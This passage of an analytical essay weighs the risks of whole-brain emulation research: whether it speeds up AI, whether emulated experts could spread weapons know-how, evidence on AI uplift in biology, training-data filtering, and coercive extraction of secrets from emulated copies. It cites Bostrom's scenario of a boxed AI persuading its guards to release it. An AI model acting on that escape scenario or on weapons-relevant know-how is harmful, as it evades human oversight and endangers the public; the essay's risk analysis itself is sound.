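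### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

Byrnes agrees that AI based on the brain's algorithms would probably arrive before emulation. An AI developer who understands most of the brain can fill the gaps with artificial parts, but an emulation has to reproduce the donor's own parts. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may also differ from the way neurons run them. If so, builders of an emulation would have to translate the donor's memories into a new format and might lose some.

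*Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that people worried about AI should want better maps of the brain's wiring. It divides the brain into two systems, which Byrnes calls "learning" and "steering" in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025). The learning system includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for planning and language. On Byrnes's theory, this system runs a few general-purpose learning algorithms. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep regions with many specialised circuits for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion.

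In machine learning terms, the steering system calculates the reward and the learning system works out how to get more of it. Byrnes wants scientists to understand the steering system first. If they understand the cortex first, engineers could build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Unfortunately, most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the brain regions that work closely with it.

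A wiring map would help much more with steering than with learning. The wiring of an adult cortex is mostly the product of learning, like the weights of a trained language model, and it would be hard to work out the training program from the weights alone. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it, so Byrnes expects a complete map to add little.

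Nearly every circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem does its own job. Byrnes estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, characterising them all would take several centuries. A map of the connections between groups could show which to study first, but not what any of them does. Byrnes also suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees, so a map of a mouse brain might mislead researchers about humans.

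The 2026 post expresses some sympathy for this view but makes two objections. Publishing a map of the whole brain, including the cortex, would make partial emulations easier to build. Knowledge of human drives may also be less useful for safety than Byrnes hopes, because it does not explain how a mind keeps its values as it becomes more intelligent and changes itself. Byrnes replied that a rule against any research that might slightly speed up AI would forbid most safety research too. The disagreement is partly about strategy, since the post gives more weight to delaying AI and Byrnes gives more to learning how to make it safe.

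Byrnes has the better argument about wiring, but it does not cover the rest of emulation research. If the learning algorithm is the dangerous part, experiments on how synapses change come closer to revealing it than any wiring map does. So one can accept Byrnes's case for mapping and still want the plasticity research, which few people work on, to wait.

The safety benefits may also come too late. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy to hope" for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s. A software engineer from a Princeton brain-mapping laboratory replied that even mapping a mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. Byrnes also expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, which would have left more time, but they have not levelled off so far.

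### How much faster would AI arrive?

An appendix to the 2026 memo estimates how much $100 million of emulation funding would speed up AI. The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, $F_1$, by the $100 million as a fraction of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, $F_2$:

$$F_1 \times F_2 = 0.03 \times 0.07 = 0.0021 \text{ years} \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The number of years until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more AI progress to contribute to but makes the $100 million a smaller share of the neuroscience done in that time.

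The 3% figure for neuroscience's share comes from a rough history of the field. Counted generously, neuroscience might deserve credit for 20% of the main advances over the whole history of deep learning. Its share is nearer 5% over the past 15 years and close to nothing over the past five. Ideas have often moved from AI to neuroscience instead. For example, AI researchers developed temporal-difference learning almost a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine signals follow a similar pattern.

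The next table shows the appendix's range, followed by three variations on its central estimate.

| Assumptions | How much sooner AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Low estimate (1% share, 5% of a year's spending) | 0.2 days |
| Central estimate (3% share, 7% of a year's spending) | 0.8 days |
| High estimate (10% share, 10% of a year's spending) | 4 days |
| Central, but relevant neuroscience gets only $0.5 billion a year | 2 days |
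| Central, but with a 10% share to allow for a breakthrough | 3 days |
| Central, but emulation research is ten times as useful to AI as other neuroscience | 8 days |

The $0.5 billion variation reflects an inconsistency in the memo. The main text gives that figure for all basic neuroscience, while the appendix assumes $1–2 billion for the relevant part alone. According to a note to readers, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendices, and they are less polished than the rest.

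The net-harm post would probably dispute the last row. The calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience, but the post opposes this research because it aims directly at the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. Nobody has measured how much difference that aim makes.

One day is also only an average. Most $100 million projects would probably not speed up AI at all, while a few might find something important. The 10% share in the table comes from a scenario in the appendix, in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of supplying a missing insight that brings AI forward by five years. In that scenario, a project with an average effect of three days would have about a 1 in 700 chance of causing the five-year jump.

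The appendix calls the one-day figure essentially negligible, yet it may outweigh the benefit that the same memo calculates. The memo gives a $100 million grant about a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that an extra year to prepare for AI would lower the risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.0021 years would then add

$$0.01 \times 0.0021 = 2.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

to the risk, which is seven times the benefit. The two are equal if an extra year is worth about 0.14 percentage points, and many people who worry about AI would say it is worth more. Both numbers are tiny and very uncertain, but on the memo's own figures the grant could easily do more harm than good.

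### Flourish

Flourish, a startup founded by former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, is already trying to turn brain research into AI. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money.

Flourish wants to make AI that needs far less electricity. It estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. Its laboratory will use electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be basic units of processing in the cortex. One of its neuroscientists hopes the data will reveal the brain's "core algorithm". The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and before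 that it plans to sell a model that can keep learning on consumer devices.

Flourish is looking for the cortex's learning algorithm rather than trying to emulate a person. Byrnes would like scientists to find that algorithm last, and Deutscher's report mentions no plan to study the circuits behind human kindness. If an emulation project published a good model of how cortical neurons learn, Flourish would have good reason to use it. This supports the claim that AI developers will use partial results.

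Other groups have similar aims. The net-harm post names Astera Neuro as another well-funded group. Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026) describes The Biological Computing Co., which feeds information to living neurons in a dish and models their responses mathematically for use in AI. One of its founders says the brain is "billions of times" more energy efficient than silicon. Flourish's figure is 30 times, so the two companies must be measuring very different things.

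*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, published in The Transmitter, calls for an institution with at least $1 billion to study intelligence through brain maps, recordings and whole-brain emulation of cognitive function. Commercial spin-offs would provide some of its income. If it came to depend on that income, it would find it hard to withhold the discoveries most useful to AI companies.

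Flourish's funding also weakens the case against emulation research in one respect. The company has $500 million, enough to fund the emulation field at its current level of roughly $25 million a year for 20 years. If Flourish is already looking for the algorithm with that much money, a small emulation project may not change much. According to the post, an insightful team could still find something Flourish would have missed. But the post also says that if Flourish or a similar group finds the algorithm and has not yet turned it into dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to give away, and it might then make sense to race for a whole emulation.

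Flourish has shown that investors will fund brain-inspired AI, but it has not yet shown that the approach works. If the company has produced nothing useful by 2031, despite good microscopes and a strong incentive, the fear that partial brain models will speed up AI will seem much less justified.

### Does it matter if AI doesn't need neuroscience?

AI companies have made enormous progress without copying the brain. In the discussion under the post, a supporter of emulation concluded from this that the companies will build superintelligence with or without help from neuroscience, unless governments stop AI research. In that case, the supporter argued, the companies can't use what emulation research discovers.

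One reply to people who want emulations for safety is that they face a dilemma. They hope an emulated person could become intelligent enough to protect humanity from AI, which assumes that human brains can do something important that AI cannot. If that is true, emulation research has to get that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it. If AI can already do everything a brain can, developers have nothing important to copy, but the emulation has no special advantage either.

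This argument counts against the plan to improve an emulation into a superintelligence, but less against other uses. Someone might want to emulate a particular trusted person for their character or memories, and a partial model that lacked both would be of little help to an AI company. Byrnes makes the related point that language models already apply existing knowledge very well, so what an animal or person knows matters less for this danger than how they work out something new.

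While AI development continues freely, the concern should probably carry little weight. By the memo's estimate, the AI industry spends $100–200 billion a year on research and development, or $100 million every four to nine hours. Emulation research would have to be extraordinarily useful to stand out against that. The post gives the concern more weight, partly because of its unusual forecast that AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. Over that long, neuroscience would have more chances to supply something that AI companies had missed.

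The concern is much more serious during a ban on large AI training runs, which is also when emulations would be most useful. The ban would stop companies' usual way of making progress, but a new learning algorithm from the brain might let someone make powerful AI with far less computing power. The author therefore regards emulation research as a hidden form of AGI research that could undermine the ban from within.

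Governments would struggle to prevent this. Inspectors can look for data centres full of chips, but a laboratory studying how mouse synapses change looks like any other neuroscience laboratory. The author hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could slow such work for a long time. Byrnes doubts it, noting that basic research that might one day help people make plagues at home is still legal everywhere and nobody is responsible for checking it.

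## Dangerous knowledge carried in an emulated mind

An emulation of an expert would contain any dangerous knowledge the expert had. If the expert had designed weapons or worked with deadly viruses, anyone who could run the emulation might be able to consult it, and anyone who could copy it might get a team of such experts. The danger is greatest for skills and secrets that the expert never wrote down, because books and AI models are easier sources for most other dangerous knowledge.

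### Which information hazards apply

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) counts both the actual and the possible spread of harmful true information as an information hazard. An emulation can therefore be a hazard before it has told anyone anything. Because the information has to be true, copying errors reduce the hazard. An emulated chemist who misremembers a procedure might cause an accident but would be a poor source for a weapons programme.

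Several of the paper's categories apply to emulated people, although it does not discuss them. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon. People are bad at memorising blueprints and genetic sequences, so most of the hazardous data in an emulation would be short, such as a password or the result of an unpublished experiment. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person could develop without further help. Bostrom notes that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it. An experienced researcher knows many things of this kind, including which promising approaches fail.

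Tacit knowledge is harder to classify. The closest category is the template hazard, which covers what people learn by imitation, such as a rival firm's way of organising its work.

Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", where knowledge endangers the person who has it. In 1932 Stalin's wife killed herself, and officials blamed appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false death certificate later received death sentences in a supposedly unrelated trial. An emulated weapons expert could face similar danger, since criminals would have reason to steal the emulation and governments to lock it away or delete it. Its saved state would keep everything that was in the scan, while a living expert's memory fades with age. Even an emulation with no secrets might be at risk, because outsiders could not easily check what it knew.

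### The carrier argument

The case for treating emulated experts as carriers of dangerous knowledge has five steps:

1. Some dangerous capabilities depend on tacit knowledge that few people have.
2. The shortage of such people keeps others from gaining those capabilities.
3. An emulation copies a person's tacit knowledge along with everything else.
4. Copies of the emulation can do the work or teach it.
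5. So emulation removes the shortage, and the barrier falls.

Historians and political scientists have collected evidence for the first two steps, all of it about living people. The steps about emulation are inferences from what an emulation is, and they are less certain than they seem.

### Unwritten knowledge in weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They base this on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. They argue that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A later programme could read the old documents but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

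Physics Today quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot effectively store or pass on by impersonal means such as computer files. An emulation would be an exception. A designer's judgement would still be tacit, and the emulated designer might be no better at explaining it, but other people could store and copy it as a computer file.

That would make uninvention much harder. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that make disarmament hard to reverse. A government that scanned its last weapon designers before they retired could dismantle its weapons but keep the designers' tacit knowledge in stored emulations.

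The Nth Country Experiment is evidence that the barrier is lower than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The aim, as quoted in Nautilus, was to find out whether such people "could produce a credible weapon design", and they did. However, they never had to build the weapon, and published physics probably helps more with design than with any other part of the job.

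The bomb has also spread. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument, lists five countries that had mastered it after the United States. So a shortage of tacit knowledge probably delays a determined government more than it stops one.

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past biological weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. The outcome also depended on management, the organisation of the work, and the social setting. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's programme and in the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made them worse, because people in a covert programme cannot freely share what they know. Ouagrham-Gormley's 2015 book adds that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved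 what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

This supports the idea that expertise is hard to transfer, but it weakens the conclusion about emulation. If building a weapon requires a working organisation, copying one expert is not enough. A hundred copies of the same virologist would all have the same gaps in their knowledge. Someone might have to emulate an entire laboratory group, including the technician who knows why the incubator malfunctions, and pay to scan each person.

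Emulated teams would be easier to keep secret, though. Living members of a covert programme risk exposure whenever they meet or travel, whereas emulations in the same data centre could talk all day without anyone outside noticing.

### What a copied expert could do

Part of a biologist's skill is manual. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes how hard it is even to move liquid with a pipette, a precise kind of dropper. The result depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid, the speed of the movement and the humidity, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. They learn by failing repeatedly while someone experienced watches.

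An emulated biologist would no longer have their original hands. A robot arm has a different reach and sense of touch, so the biologist would have to relearn movements that used to be automatic. Judgement should transfer better, since an expert looking through a camera could still tell that a dish of cells was unhealthy, even without being able to explain how. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix the next one, as an essential skill that nobody can get from a textbook alone. An emulation could use that skill to guide someone who has a laboratory and can do the physical work.

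Robots can already do some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to join pieces of DNA. An emulated biologist could presumably use such a robot too. The project would still need premises, equipment and materials, which are easier for the authorities to notice than a conversation.

The emulated expert might also refuse to help. Most people who study dangerous viruses want to prevent disease, and a faithful copy would want the same. Refusal is a real safeguard, but a rare donor who is willing to help could undermine it. Suppose one of the 1,000 people with a certain skill would help a terrorist group. If the group finds that person today, it gains one worker, who can only be in one place and will eventually die. If the same person became a donor, the group could run as many copies as it could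 afford.

Copying errors could also make an emulated mind less likely to refuse, if they damage its character more than its abilities. A flawed copy of a conscientious virologist might then retain the expertise but be less careful about how it is used. Separately, captors could try to extract the knowledge without the person's consent.

### Whether AI already supplies the knowledge

Dangerous knowledge in an emulated mind matters less if people can get the same help from a chatbot. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of the tacit-knowledge barrier. Language models may be eroding it faster.

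Language models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices using language models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. A researcher writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

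Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice.

#### The laboratory trial

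Laboratory work has been a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged their work did not know which group each person was in.

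| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for completing all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, made the forecasts. They overestimated how well participants would do, both with and without the models. The models did not help participants finish the core tasks, but participants who had them got further through most procedures and grew their cells about six days sooner.

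Hong and colleagues combine all five tasks and estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence of no benefit.

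It would be natural to conclude that novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given them bad advice. In a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be about twice as high as it first appeared:

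$$\frac{12}{56} \approx 21\% \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{12}{29} \approx 41\%$$

Even after the correction, 17 people had a workable plan and failed, so practical skill probably mattered too. But it mattered less than the headline result suggests. The cell-growing task is further evidence of this. The researchers had expected it to be difficult because it seems to need tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it.

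Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports mixed evidence on laboratory help, but says current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks built around raw experimental data. AI companies are therefore working on the same kind of judgement an emulated expert would offer.

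Some doubts remain. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique matters more than reading about it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it with lab work. In a 2024 podcast from George Mason University, Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This argument is weaker now that models have improved a lot, though robots and laboratory software still need skilled operators.

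#### An emulated tutor

An emulated expert might well be a better tutor than a chatbot, since the expert could watch a novice work and notice mistakes that the novice would not think to mention. But the expert would be very expensive. The trial ran for 39 sessions of four hours. At $40,000 an hour, the cost of renting 20,000 chips, an emulated tutor for the whole course would cost

$$39 \times 4 \times \$40{,}000 \approx \$6.2 \text{ million}$$

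Running the tutor faster would not help much, because the student would still learn at human speed. A government could afford an emulated tutor, but it could usually hire a living expert for far less. A small terrorist group probably couldn't afford one until computing became much cheaper.

A better tutor might also raise the danger less than expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters judged the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That is only a judgement, but it makes sense if an attacker also needs money, materials and a motive.

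AI will probably supply most ordinary laboratory know-how well before anyone can emulate a biologist. The concern about emulated minds carrying dangerous knowledge is stronger for secrets from closed programmes. A language model cannot have learned what a weapons designer saw in a classified test and never wrote down. It might work this out, but it could need experiments that governments would notice, whereas an emulation of the designer would only need to remember it.

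### Filtering an AI's knowledge and choosing a donor's

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of an AI built from scratch by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion weights each, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents using a list of key terms, then used a classifier, a smaller AI model, to select which of those to remove.

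The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous material and did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool.

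The equivalent for an emulation would be to filter the donor's education, but it is decades too late to do that by the time anyone wants to scan an adult. The team could choose a donor who had never studied biology, but without a record of everything the donor had learned, it could not be sure what they had picked up elsewhere.

An emulation of an ignorant donor would also have the same weakness as a filtered model, but worse. With full plasticity, it would remember a dangerous document it had read, whereas a filtered model does not keep the document after the conversation ends. Running at five times human speed, the emulation could complete four years of study in about ten months.

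An emulation could not get years of laboratory practice from a library. Choosing a donor who lacks dangerous knowledge therefore protects better against tacit knowledge than against explicit knowledge. Filtering a language model's training data mostly protects better against explicit knowledge, because it removes written knowledge, which language models learn best.

Emulating only people who lack dangerous knowledge would also rule out some useful work. A project that wanted emulated scientists to work on vaccines would need donors who understand how viruses spread and escape the immune system, and some of that understanding would also help an attacker. An AI developer can train one model on filtered data for the public and another on unfiltered data for approved laboratories. To offer both versions, an emulation project would need two donors or a way to remove memories from a copy.

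### An emulation that wants to talk

An emulated expert might also be eager to share dangerous knowledge, out of ideology, resentment or a belief in open science. Living experts can already do this by publishing what they know or by moving abroad to work for another government. If the knowledge can be fully written down, an emulated author adds little to the risk, because a document spreads just as easily whoever wrote it.

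A living expert can teach only a few apprentices at a time, and has to stop when arrested or too old to continue. An emulated expert could teach as many students as the available computers allowed, with each copy watching one student through a camera. Shutting down one copy would not stop the others. The threat of prison might also deter an emulation less than it deters a living person, if another copy was safe in a different country.

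An emulation could try to persuade people as well as inform them. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence whose only contact with the world was a text conversation might talk its human guards into letting it out. An emulation of an ordinary person would not be superhumanly persuasive, but it could have some advantages over a human prisoner. If it ran at five times human speed, it would have five minutes to plan for every minute that passed for the guard. A guard could also find it hard to refuse someone who remembers having a family and says, perhaps correctly, that nobody has the right to keep them there.

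An emulation could do harm through persuasion even if it never left its computer. Bostrom uses the term "role model hazard" for the risk that people become worse through exposure to bad examples. An emulated extremist could keep recruiting for decades after the donor's death and, unlike recorded speeches, could answer each follower personally. A language model trained on the extremist's speeches could do much of this for far less money, since style is the easiest part of a person to imitate. But followers might care a great deal about whether they were talking to their leader or to an imitation.

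## Drawing information out of an emulation against the person's will

Someone with access to an emulation could try to extract the donor's secrets, even if the donor had refused to share them, by reading them from the stored scan or by running a copy and questioning it. Nobody can do either today. Reading the scan would require a theory of how brains record memories, while questioning a copy would require a working emulation but no such theory, because the copy could remember the secrets itself.

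This worry predates most research on emulation. In *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?*, Witham (1993) asked how a person preparing to be uploaded could protect their privacy afterwards. Witham sent the message on 1 June 1993 to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to defend privacy with cryptography, and to the Extropians, a list for futurists. Witham saw that even if people had strong encryption, tamper-proof computers, and perhaps even memorised secrets that nobody could decode from an upload's data, someone could still copy the person and force the secret out of the copy. Witham asked whether anyone could prevent this, or stay secure if it happened, and had no answer.

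### Where a memory might be

Reading a memory from a scan would first require knowing which physical changes in the brain hold it. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026) reviews the main candidates and finds none of them proven. The evidence for the leading one, synaptic strength, is mixed. When a mouse learns to fear a sound, synapses in its amygdala become stronger. But experimenters have chemically reversed the strengthening that came with a fear memory and still brought the memory back. Some memories even seem to survive when an insect rebuilds its brain during metamorphosis or a flatworm grows a new head.

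Such results have led some scientists to look for memories inside the cell, in molecules such as RNA or in chemical marks on DNA. Experimenters have apparently used RNA to transfer very simple memories between sea slugs. Other scientists study the group of neurons that was active during learning. Reactivating those neurons often makes the animal behave as if it remembers. This helps show which cells take part in a memory, but not how they store it.

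The University of Tsukuba describes an experiment in which mice in artificial hibernation lost more than half the synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but their recall was unimpaired. Either the memories did not depend on those synapses, or the brain stored them redundantly. Redundancy would help anyone trying to read a scan, since a memory might survive much damage.

Researchers also disagree about how a memory appears in the brain's wiring. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (*Science*, 2025) reports that neurons active during learning were not much more likely to connect to each other than to other neurons. But *GRASPing experience-dependent protein expression signatures enriched for hippocampal engram cell synapses* cites imaging of the same pathway in which such neurons were more likely to be connected before learning and then formed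 new synapses with each other. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* notes that the field has no agreed definition of a memory cell, so the groups may have labelled different cells.

Mace and colleagues suggest that the physical form of a memory could vary between species, individuals and even systems within one brain. If so, a method of reading memories that worked on one donor's scan might fail on another's.

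### Attempts to read a memory from wiring

Nobody is known to have decoded a specific, non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain's synapses. Aspirational Neuroscience offers $100,000 to anyone who does. The prize was still on offer in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) published a panel discussion of the problem, *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* The Brain Inspired podcast's page for the discussion lists obstacles including the slow work of proofreading wiring maps and disagreement about what counts as a non-trivial memory. In describing the prize, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) suggested a mouse's fear of a particular sound as a suitable target, which is a much simpler memory than a password.

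Reading does work in simplified computer models. Goldt, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity*, studied networks in which each memory $\mu$ is a pattern of active and inactive neurons, with $X_{\mu i}$ equal to +1 if neuron $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. The strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

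$$J_{ij} = \max(0,\; W_{ij} - \tau + \zeta_{ij}), \qquad W_{ij} \propto \sum_{\mu} X_{\mu i} X_{\mu j}$$

$W_{ij}$ is large if neurons $i$ and $j$ tend to be active in the same memories. The threshold $\tau$ removes weak connections, and $\zeta_{ij}$ is random noise. Goldt and colleagues worked backwards from the finished connections to the patterns.

With 1,000 neurons and fairly low noise, the method recovered 25 patterns in all twenty trials but failed every time with 36. A classic network of that size can store about 140 patterns, so the method fails long before the network is full. The gap widens as networks grow. A network with a thousand times as many neurons could store a thousand times as many patterns, but by the paper's scaling estimates the method could read only about 30 to 130 times as many.

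A real brain would be much harder to read. Goldt and colleagues knew the rule used to store the patterns, but nobody knows the rule the brain uses. Their method also produces only a list of neurons that were active together. Turning that list into a password would require knowing what those neurons represented for that donor.

### What neuroscientists expect

The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues is the best evidence on whether specialists think reading will ever be possible. Between August and October 2024, they emailed about 4,100 working addresses and received 312 responses, 33 from experts on the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The invitation did not mention brain preservation or emulation, which should have reduced the bias towards enthusiasts, but fewer than one in twelve people replied.

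In response to one question, 45.6% of respondents agreed that, with far more advanced science than today's, someone could in principle read at least one specific memory from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, down to its individual biomolecules. Another 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed to read the memory, 46.5% chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43.0% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A thief with only a scan would have neither, though one who knew the donor well might know something about the donor's experiences and mental states.

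Respondents gave a median 41% chance of decoding "at least some" memories from a preserved brain, assuming ideal preservation with chemicals and then deep cooling. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents seem to have held a view near the median. The memory experts had a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

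People who work on preserving brains are more confident than neuroscientists that memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, though they also have more reason to hope this is true. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), 81% agreed, compared with 70.5% of the neuroscientists.

None of these answers is an estimate of the chance of recovering a particular secret. "At least some" memories could mean only a fear of dogs and a route to school. The survey had no separate questions about memories of events and memories of skills, so its results don't show whether a virologist's laboratory technique would be easier to recover than a conversation.

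The survey's median respondent also gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10% chance of a human by 2075. AI may bring those dates forward. But if the order is right, neuroscientists will have decades to practise reading memories in animals before anyone can question a human emulation.

### Decoding a living brain

News reports about "reading memories" usually describe decoding the activity of a living brain, which is not the same thing. In USC Viterbi's *Unlocking the Brain's Filing Cabinet* (2025), researchers recorded individual neurons in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients during a short-term memory test. They could tell from the signals whether a patient was recalling an animal, a plant, a building, a vehicle or a small tool. PNPL (2026) asked contest entrants to use magnetic signals measured outside the head to identify the word a person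 was hearing. The contest's dataset has over 100 hours of recordings, about 80 of them from one person.

These methods detect what someone is hearing or recalling at the time. They cannot search for a memory that the person is not using, and they need many examples from people who cooperate. They would not work on a stored scan, because it has no activity.

Methods for decoding thoughts from brain activity might work well on a running emulation, because its operator could record every modelled neuron for as long as there was computing power to run it. If a question brought the answer to mind, the answer might show up in the emulation's activity even if the emulation said nothing. This is an extrapolation from crude results, such as telling an animal from a vehicle, which is far easier than decoding a sentence.

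### Questioning a copy that doesn't remember

Goldt and colleagues also considered running their model networks instead of reading the connections. If a network starts from a distorted version of a stored pattern, it can settle into the complete one. More realistic versions of the network would probably recover nothing from a random start. Questions can help a person remember in a similar way, so someone who already knew part of a secret would have a better chance of getting the rest.

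A living person who refuses to answer remembers the questions and can prepare for the next attempt. But if the questioner restarts an emulation from a saved state, only the questioner learns from the previous attempt. The new copy does not know what earlier copies said, or that there were any. Salamon proposed the same kind of restart as a safety test, so a laboratory that could test emulations this way could also question them repeatedly.

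Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, that comes to about 95%. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure $p$. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 to $40,000 for an hour of an emulation's time, 300 one-hour attempts would cost $2.4 million to $12 million. A government could easily afford that for an important secret. At five times human speed, the attempts would take two and a half days.

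Real attempts would not be independent, because they would all begin with the same person in the same state. If the software is deterministic and the questioner changes nothing, all 300 runs will be identical and count as one attempt. Even if the runs differ, the donor may be someone who would never tell, or who doesn't know the answer. Suppose half of all donors would reveal a secret in 2% of attempts and the other half never would. The average chance is still 1%, but now 300 attempts succeed with probability

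$$0.5 \times (1-0.98^{300}) \approx 50\%$$

In general, the more people differ from one another, the less repetition achieves for a given average chance of success.

A questioner who learns from failed attempts is likely to succeed sooner. If $p$, the chance of success on each attempt, started at 1% and rose by just 0.01 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success would reach 95% after 164 attempts, instead of the 299 needed if $p$ stayed at 1%. Whether repetition is a serious threat therefore depends mainly on whether failed attempts teach the questioner anything useful about this donor.

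The questioner also has to recognise a true answer. Suppose 1% of attempts produce the truth and 10% produce something false. Three hundred attempts would give about 3 true answers and 30 false ones. The questioner may be able to test all 33 if the secret is a password, but may have no way to check them if it is what was said in a private conversation. True answers should at least match across attempts, but matching answers could also come from a lie the donor had prepared before the scan, or from a false memory caused by a copying error.

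Some secrets also go out of date. A living donor who learns of a theft can change a password, and an old saved state will not contain the new one. But a weapon design or something a colleague said in confidence may stay sensitive for decades.

### What the law would cover

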